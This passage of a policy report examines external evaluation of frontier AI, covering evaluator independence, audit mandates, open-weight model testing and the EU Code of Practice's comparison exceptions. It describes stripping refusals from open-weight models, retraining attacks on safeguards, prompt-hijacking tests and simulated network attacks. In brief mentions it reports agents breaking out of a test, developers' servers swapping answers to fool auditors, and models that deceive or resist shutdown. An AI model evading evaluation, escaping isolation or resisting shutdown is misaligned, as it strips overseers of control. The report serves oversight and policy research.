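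Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Other professions usually treat it as a warning sign when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get nearly 17% from each. A big consulting firm would easily stay below these thresholds because most of its income comes from elsewhere, but some of that income may come from helping businesses use the developer's products. A strict limit could therefore exclude specialist evaluators and leave the work to firms with a different conflict of interest.

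Voluntary promises usually leave evaluators' qualifications and independence undefined. Desai points out that the September accord between the White House and six AI companies requires outside assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, an auditor could help design a company's safeguards and then approve them.

### Effective altruism and other ties

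Some of METR's critics object to its people more than to its funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the effective altruism movement and to the companies they would police. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing groups too close to the leading developers.

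Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to evaluate its models.

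An evaluator committed to effective altruism might exaggerate a model's danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. METR's record offers little evidence of exaggeration, since METR agreed in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low. The worry about friendships is harder to dismiss because, although METR has criticised Anthropic in public, nobody can know what it would have written with fewer connections there.

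Excluding everyone with ties to effective altruism would be a mistake while the field is this small. It would be hard to justify even in a larger field, since people who worry about a danger are often the ones who learn to test for it. A better rule would bar people from assessing a company in which they or their close family have a direct stake. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it.

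### Government testers

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for income. The politicians who oversee them can give them the legal power to demand access, but can also interfere with their work. The American testing centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November 2026, officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, which puts that independence in doubt.

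The story relies on unnamed sources and does not prove that anyone changed a test result. But an informal line to the White House is worrying because it leaves so little trace. The administration also has a strong interest in the testers' findings. It wants American companies to stay ahead, has restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and is in a legal fight with Anthropic. If the centre reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, or that a rival's model was safe, many people would wonder whether the result was based only on technical evidence.

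The administration would still have some influence over private evaluators, because under the FRONTIER Act an official in the same department would license them, and the administration could revoke those licences.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to leave most audits to private organisations, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the right experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. That could protect it from any one government, if the US government agreed to share control. The American body they take as their model, which oversees company auditors, has been affected by politics. It lost its chair after new leaders took over the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and again in 2025.

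A sensible division would give governments the tests that need classified knowledge and leave most of the rest to evaluators that politicians can't easily dismiss.

### Box-ticking or a better market?

Opponents of a mandate expect it to produce paperwork. Once a test is legally required, companies train for it. If demand for evaluators grows faster than the supply of good ones, bad ones will fill the gap. New York City's law on hiring tools, which the Center for Democracy and Technology criticises, is a good example. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, and when researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

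Supporters reply that good evaluators won't appear without a mandate. Few people will spend years learning a trade whose customers can cancel at any time, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues add that some companies, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't sell products yet, so customers can't pressure them. In the 1930s the United States began requiring listed companies to have their accounts audited, and accountancy grew into a very large profession, though this took a long time. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other fields took decades of hard experience to build credible assurance.

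Some of the market is already growing without a mandate. The main American accountants' body and the company AIUC now offer a joint service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The service suits businesses that want to reassure their customers, but those customers are unlikely to pay extra to learn whether the underlying model could help someone else make a weapon.

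Both sides could be right, because a mandate creates a market for whatever satisfies the law. If the developer chooses the auditor and any signed report will do, the most successful auditors will be quick, cheap and agreeable. The most important lesson from Gujarat is that a reputation for missing problems loses auditors business when a regulator assigns them and sometimes has a second team repeat their work. A badly designed mandate could be worse than none, because it would give weak audits the authority of the law.

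Governments could also start smaller by requiring audits only for the AI they buy for health care and defence. This would create steady demand without forcing every developer to find an evaluator at once. The EU's Code and the FRONTIER Act both allow for a shortage of evaluators, but the Act's time limit would start to run as soon as one licensed verifier had capacity, which might leave several developers competing for a single firm.

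### Which harms would get tested?

The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. This is a real risk if lawmakers build a mandate around existing evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, external evaluators with privileged access mostly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers and for deception. They rarely examine a developer's governance or safety culture, or how well it detects criminals who spread a harmful project across several accounts.

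Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots helping users harm themselves, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out. Families have already gone to court over harms like these. Assessing them requires expertise in fields such as child psychology, while a bioweapons test requires experts in fields such as virology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers whether it should become a profession. If the first professional qualifications cover only catastrophic risks, evaluators will have little reason to learn to assess other harms.

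## Does publishing a model's weights do the job of external evaluation?

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download and test it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will, and outsiders can't start until the developer has released it. Evaluators are scarce, and developers decide which of them may test an unreleased model. Open weights seem to ease the shortage and remove the developer's control over who tests the model. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, argues similarly that the more transparent open systems allow robust research that others can verify, including research on the dangers the Code covers. Hugging Face has an interest because it hosts such models, but it is largely right on this point.

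### What a download makes possible

Someone with the weights can see and change everything inside a model and train it further. If they run it on their own machines, they also don't have to trust the developer's server, so they avoid the swapped answers that fooled auditors in the experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho.

The developer can't watch the tests either. For the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's testers at CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. Z.ai therefore had no chance to see their private questions and train its next model on them. CAISI checked that it had set the model up properly by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

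A downloaded model also stays the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that providers can't change or discontinue a model that people already have. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR a new version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partway through METR's test. Researchers can rerun a test on the same open-weight model years later, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with METR's study of that company.

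Researchers who download a model can also publish what they find. OpenAI's contracts, excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), require outsiders who assess an unreleased model to get written approval before publishing. Researchers who download a model sign no such contract. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test in good faith. Some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards.

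### What the weights leave out

Developers usually release weights without the training data, so an evaluator can't easily check whether the model has already seen the questions in a public test, or whether the developer removed dangerous material before training. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which removing such material greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and another in which it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They find the difference hard to explain, partly because developers often don't report how much they removed.

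Developers' documentation fills few of these gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, which is the developer's description of the model, and 75.2% included material specifically about safety. But this was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. More popular models were no better documented, since the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered.

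Developers usually train the published version to refuse harmful requests, so it isn't the helpful-only version that evaluators want for measuring full capability. Evaluators can try to make one themselves, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. But a homemade version is less reliable evidence than the developer's own, because removing the refusals may damage the model's other abilities and make the model look less dangerous than it is.

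Computing power also limits who can test a published model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, fits on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. With the same compression, it would need about 20 such chips just to hold the weights. A university group can rent access from a company that hosts the model, but may then be limited to sending requests to that company's server, as with a closed model.

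Once a model is running, many tests are affordable. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It costs much more to find out how dangerous a model could become with further training, although just removing its refusals can be cheap.

### What outsiders have found

American and British government testers have examined several of the leading Chinese open-weight models soon after they appeared.

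| Model | Release | Outside test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, the same month | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, the same month | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, in a report dated 8 July | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
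| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 online, with the weights due by 27 July | UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well below the best closed models |

The report on GLM-5.2 quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so it probably became public at least a month after the model's release.

That report shows what outsiders can add without the developer's help. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on a private set of programming tasks, which Z.ai couldn't have trained it on, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

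Z.ai had also published no results on hacking, on its safeguards, or on how well the model resists hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent. The government testers supplied results on all three. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

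But evaluators with full access to a model don't always use all of it. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but didn't test a version with its refusals removed. It acknowledged that its results therefore show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI mainly wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards made little difference to the tests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again.

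The result for Kimi K3 was more worrying. UK AISI / CAISI gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without further help if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

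The testers published this finding four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and Moonshot then released them. The release may have been defensible, since four closed models already on sale had completed the same attack, some much more reliably. But nobody was responsible for deciding whether the finding justified a delay. The testers had also run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, which wouldn't have been a problem if they'd had the weights.

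Academic researchers have also used open weights to test whether developers can build in safeguards that people can't remove. Inventors of such safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, even the best held for only several hundred training steps. A step can include many examples, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, inventors shouldn't be the only people to test such claims, and open weights let anyone with modest resources do so.

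One outsider working alone can also publish quickly. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) appeared about two weeks after the weights were due and covered honesty, persuasion, dangerous knowledge and several other subjects. Agarwal tested the model through Moonshot's own service with its reasoning on, and through another company's copy of the weights with its reasoning off. The audit is still weak evidence about whether Kimi K3 is safe.

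### How many open models does anyone test?

Nobody seems to have counted how many open-weight models get a serious outside test. The government reports cover a handful of prominent Chinese models, while Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day, most of them variants of existing ones. Most of these new models probably don't need one, because they are small or add little to the original. But a variant can be more dangerous than the model it came from, and few people would notice.

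The evidence on developers' own tests is clearer. Casper and colleagues read technical reports from the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, choosing the report for each one's most popular model or family. Six organisations mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could make its model, gpt-oss, do by retraining it. None reported releasing a model in stages for safety reasons, or training it to resist tampering. Some developers may have done these things without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on tests they don't know about.

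Open-source software can also go unchecked, even though anyone can read the code. OpenSSL, which secures much of the traffic on the web, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Many people used the code and assumed that somebody else was checking it. Requiring external evaluation makes one named organisation responsible for checking.

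### Why a test after release may come too late

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues checked. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies will still work and people can pass them on.

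The OpenSSL comparison fails here because somebody who wants to misuse an AI model has no reason to install a safer one. After researchers reported Heartbleed, careful users made themselves safer by installing a corrected version of OpenSSL.

According to AISI, developers who publish a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor how people use it, ban abusive customers or improve safeguards for everyone when someone finds a weakness. If a test took a month and the model was as popular as gpt-oss-120b, there would be around three million downloads before the result appeared. Many of those would be automated or repeated, but a single download is enough for a criminal to misuse the model.

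Testing a model after its weights are published can still help. Companies can decide not to build on the model, hosting sites can remove it, and defenders can strengthen the systems it could be used to attack. Testing after release may be good enough if the worst a model can do is give bad advice or treat some users unfairly, but it is a poor safeguard if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

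A developer can avoid some of this problem by first releasing a model to a limited group or through an online service, and publishing the weights only after outsiders have tested it. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 left up to 11 days between the online launch and the release of the weights. That was enough for a preliminary government test, but less than half of the 20 business days that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Waiting for outside tests would delay open-source developers but wouldn't prevent them from publishing.

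### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. So OpenAI retrained the larger model itself before release, as a well-funded and technically skilled attacker might. It first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

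*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that these retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level of danger the company calls "High". OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that the retrained versions didn't reach that level either, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI kept the retrained versions private.

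This was a much better test for an open-weight model than trying out the version people would download. But OpenAI chose the attack, most of the tests and the pass mark. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods, and gave them a draft of the research paper, details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

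METR (2025) described its role as intentionally narrow. A recommendation counted only if it concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because o3 had outscored the experts on the other three biology tests. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on similar problems, which made the simulated attack more realistic.

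OpenAI told METR that it had set score thresholds in advance for stopping the release, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR therefore couldn't check the most important step in the argument, from the test scores to the conclusion that the model was below "High". METR also didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or consider the possibility that a biology company would retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result, which others could misuse.

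OpenAI says it chose a review of its methods over independent tests because few outsiders have the equipment and expertise to retrain a model on this scale. That is a good reason not to ask outsiders to repeat the retraining, but a weaker reason not to let them test the retrained model, which takes far fewer resources. SecureBio did test a retrained version on biological tasks and found it generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that nobody had retrained for the comparison, but less reliable than o3. OpenAI reports no similar outside test for hacking.

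The episode is nevertheless the best example so far of outsiders improving an open-weight model's safety tests while the developer could still decide not to release it. Researchers who downloaded gpt-oss after its release had more freedom than METR but could not influence that decision.

### What the European Code accepts

Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice accepts a public download as a way to give evaluators access after release. A developer that publishes the weights of its most capable released version has given evaluators that version. They can also see any reasoning the model produces, since anyone running the model can read it.

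Measure 3.5 separately calls for access to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give the helpful-only version as an example, "if it exists". If the developer never made one, the published model may itself be the version with the fewest safeguards, and the download would be enough. If the developer did make one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, the ordinary download doesn't include it. (OpenAI probably trained gpt-oss-120b with too little computing power for the Act to presume systemic risk, so it is only an illustration here.)

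On the most natural reading, a download doesn't meet this part of Measure 3.5 when the developer has a helpful-only version. Evaluators may be able to remove the safeguards themselves, but they still wouldn't have the developer's version, and testing their own may underestimate what the model can do.

Publishing the helpful-only version too would meet the demand, but would give it to criminals as well as evaluators. The developer should instead share it privately with people it has vetted. The Code allows this by letting the developer set different selection criteria and security measures for each kind of access.

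Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory that plans to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk to have outside evaluators test it before release, just as it would for a closed model, unless one of the usual two exceptions applies. The fact that outsiders will later be able to download the model doesn't replace those tests.

The tests also have to reflect what people could do with the weights. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators should try at least as hard as the relevant attackers to bring out a model's abilities. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, so testing only the published version wouldn't be enough. Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that can withstand such retraining, and mentions initially withholding the weights as one way to reduce risk.

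If the risks later prove unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A developer can do this with a closed model but not with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so testing before release matters more when the weights are open.

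## Does a comparable open model make testing a new one unnecessary?

A developer may accept that nobody can recall a published model but still see little point in testing it first if people can already download one that is just as capable. The developer may argue that a criminal would gain almost nothing from the new model, so holding it back would protect nobody. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

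### Where the argument comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the argument its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. An open model that gives out biological information adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Their paper built on an earlier policy brief that recommended the same comparison, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises that brief.

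Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models, and third, assesses how well current defences cope with it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, and the fifth is to estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states what is uncertain or assumed. The team applied these steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

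They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images, because people had retrained open image models to depict specific individuals. They also said the framework couldn't settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

In July 2024 NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited both works in its comments on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice. The group saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and wanted developers to devote more of their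 limited effort to discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images.

The evidence on hacking has changed since then. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. In November 2026 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. This was a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, not a crime, but it means we can't assume the marginal risk is still as low as it was in 2024.

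### Which baseline?

Suppose an attack succeeds 1.0% of the time when the attacker has only a search engine, 1.5% with an existing open model and 1.6% with a new one. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points compared with the existing model, or one extra success per 1,000 attempts, and 0.6 points compared with the search engine, or six extra successes.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably use the 0.1 points, because that is how much publishing it would add. A legislature writing a rule for all open models should pay more attention to the 0.6, because the rule will also govern models like the one that added the first 0.5. Researchers have to choose a baseline too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from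 AI, which makes the marginal risk of AI look larger than a comparison with the best open model already available would.

The success rate also doesn't account for how many people try. If the new model is cheaper or easier to use, and attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,200, about 19 attacks will succeed instead of 15. Harm would grow by more than a quarter even though the success rate barely changed.

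Small additions can also accumulate. If ten models in a row each add 0.1 percentage points, the success rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai itself. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

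A more basic difficulty is that nobody can know the 1.6% figure without testing the new model. Low marginal risk may be a good reason to release a tested model, but it is a poor reason to skip the test. The developer could supply the figure itself, but it would have an incentive to find that its model adds little risk. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

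The argument also covers only some of the dangers. Kapoor and colleagues limited their framework to deliberate misuse and left out scenarios in which AI takes over. If a new model deceives its users or resists being shut down, the availability of an equally capable model that behaves well doesn't reduce the harm.

### Comparing an open model with a closed one

Two models with the same abilities can pose different risks if only one has safeguards that work. Developers of open models sometimes point to closed models that can already do the same things, but that doesn't show that the risks are the same.

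Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this result.

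Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3 more favourably. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove, so both accounts could be true.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, because people can get around their safeguards too. That is a good reason to test both models' safeguards before comparing them. Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or cut off their access.

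### The Code's test, step by step

The Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models turns a version of the marginal-risk argument into a rule. The developer compares its new model with a reference model one risk at a time, so the new model might need external testing for hacking but not for manipulation.

Appendix 2, by Samwald and colleagues, sets three conditions for a reference model:

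1. It was on the market before the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, or it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

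Some older models could meet the first condition even if nobody had assessed them under the Code. CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* lists GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the systemic-risk class. All three could qualify because they were on sale before the cut-off date.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must have no reasonably foreseeable way of causing the harm in question that differs materially from the reference model's. The developer also runs relevant "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, for instance in their safeguards, that could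 foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin.

The last part of the comparison should stop a developer from using its own closed model as the reference for an equally capable one whose weights it plans to publish. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes how a developer distributes a model and how easily people can remove its safeguards.

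A developer whose model passes still has to evaluate it internally but doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates to the AI Office also stop. The developer must justify the comparison in its report, which the AI Office normally gets by the day of release. But a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later, so officials might first read the justification for skipping outside tests three weeks after people had started downloading the model.

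A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than previously thought. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. Six months is reasonable for a closed model, which the developer can still restrict, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

### When can a rival's open model be the reference?

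A developer can download a rival's open-weight model and run the benchmarks on it, but it may need more information than the weights provide. Under Appendix 2, a developer is assumed to know enough about another company's model only if it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Many open-weight developers don't publish that much about training. A developer with less information could still argue that it knew enough, but it would have to leave a wider safety margin.

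For recent models, the first condition is the bigger obstacle. Developers that haven't signed the Code, including Meta and the major Chinese ones, haven't committed to completing its risk assessment or sending the AI Office the report it requires. Unless they do so anyway, their newer models can't serve as references. GLM-5.3 would probably also fail the third condition for cyberattacks, given what Anthropic and Epoch AI found.

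Open models from before July 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, don't have this problem. But a developer could use them as the comparison only if its new model scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and few companies would spend enough to train a model with systemic risk in late 2026 only to get one that weak. Developers will probably use the exception mostly for minor updates and smaller versions of their own models.

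### Commitment 6 is much looser

The Code has a second rule based on comparison. Under Commitment 6, developers protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

| | "Similarly safe or safer" | Commitment 6 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can skip | Outside tests and some reporting | Security measures |
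| Comparison model | One that meets the three conditions, open or closed | Any model available for download |
| Must the comparison model be safe? | Yes | No |
| Capability of the new model | Equal or lower, apart from minor gains | Lower |
| Method of comparison | Benchmarks and other checks, for each risk | Not specified |
| If the comparison model turns out to be dangerous | Six months to find another or do the skipped work | No change |

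Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, when Ergo scored 323 on a general index of ability, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. If the index measures their capabilities fairly and Ergo counts as a model with systemic risk, Amazon had no duty under Commitment 6 to protect Ergo's weights in the 27 days between the two releases. But Amazon couldn't use Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid outside tests of Ergo unless Kimi K3.1 Pro had also gone through the Code's assessment.

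The looser rule makes some sense for theft. A thief who can download a better model has little to gain from stealing a worse one, whether or not the better one is safe. But a model that is worse overall may still be better at one dangerous task, and the Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means inferior at everything.

The exemption also covers security measures that aren't aimed at theft, such as isolating a model so that it can't escape and checking its training data for tampering. These measures are just as useful when a comparable model can be downloaded. OpenAI's agents did their damage by breaking out of a test, and a weaker model could do the same if its developer stopped isolating it. Other parts of the Code may still require developers to deal with these dangers, but limiting the exemption to measures against theft would be safer.

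### Does each release lower the bar for the next?

Suppose model A has passed outside tests, and its developer then releases model B, which scores one point higher on a relevant benchmark. The developer considers the gain negligible and skips outside testing. If B can then serve as the reference for C, and C for D, the developer could eventually release a model that scores ten points higher than A with no outside testing since A.

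The Code doesn't expressly forbid using B as the reference model for C, but it is better read as forbidding it. A recent reference model must have completed the full risk assessment. If a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2 requires the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that same assessment. This implies that a model like B, which relied on the exception, hasn't completed it. The developer would therefore have to compare C with A, and a ten-point gain would be obvious. A developer could reply that B completed every part that applied to it, so the AI Office should settle the question in guidance.

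Even on the stricter reading, a series of models can go without outside testing if the first one had none. A model from before July 2025 can be a reference without any assessment under the Code. If a later model had no outside tests because its developer found no qualified evaluators, it can also be a reference, and similar successors could then skip outside tests even if evaluators had become available by then. Requiring outside tests of every reference model would close this gap, but it would take more of the evaluators' time.

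Commitment 6 doesn't create the same kind of chain, because it exempts only models weaker than one people can already download. If thieves stole an exempt model and put it online, the best downloadable model would be no better than before. But whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model, every weaker model becomes exempt, even if the publisher tested nothing, so one careless company can end the security duties of many others.

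### How many models does the argument cover?

That depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap vary with the measure. Raschka took the best open models' scores on 3 December 2026 and found when a closed model on public sale first matched them. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using only hacking tests. AISI's estimates are from July.

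| What the tests measured | Best open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 (93 days) |
| General ability, American models only (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | About 6 (177 days) |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months between open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index. Raschka's lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, and was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. All these comparisons leave out closed models that companies use only internally, so the real gap may be larger.

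A model's general score can be a poor guide to a particular danger. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the best closed models on general ability when Moonshot published its weights, but the joint British and American tests found it well behind them at hacking. A closed model that matched Kimi K3 on general ability might therefore be much better at hacking, and so still add a lot to what criminals could do.

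Most new models are weaker than the best open one, so the argument applies to many of them, but not to the few that most need testing. On the ranking Mozilla used in September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so the developers of the top four could not cite an equally capable open model. For a few months after release, any danger such a model poses is one that open models don't already pose.

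The argument also fails for any open model that is more capable than all earlier ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and Kimi K3 overtook it at hacking the following month. The argument works best for models like Ergo, which are released after a stronger open model, but only for the kinds of misuse where the earlier model is at least as capable.

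Tse and colleagues recommend setting the scrutiny of an open model by how it compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those that equal them would get shared testing methods, and those well below would get lighter measures. The researchers also consider it necessary to test any open-weight release for what attackers could make it do by retraining it. But by Raschka's figures, no open model exceeded the best closed ones in December 2026, so the specific recommendation of an outside audit would have applied to none of them. Nor would it have applied to GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox.

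## Should open-source models be exempt?

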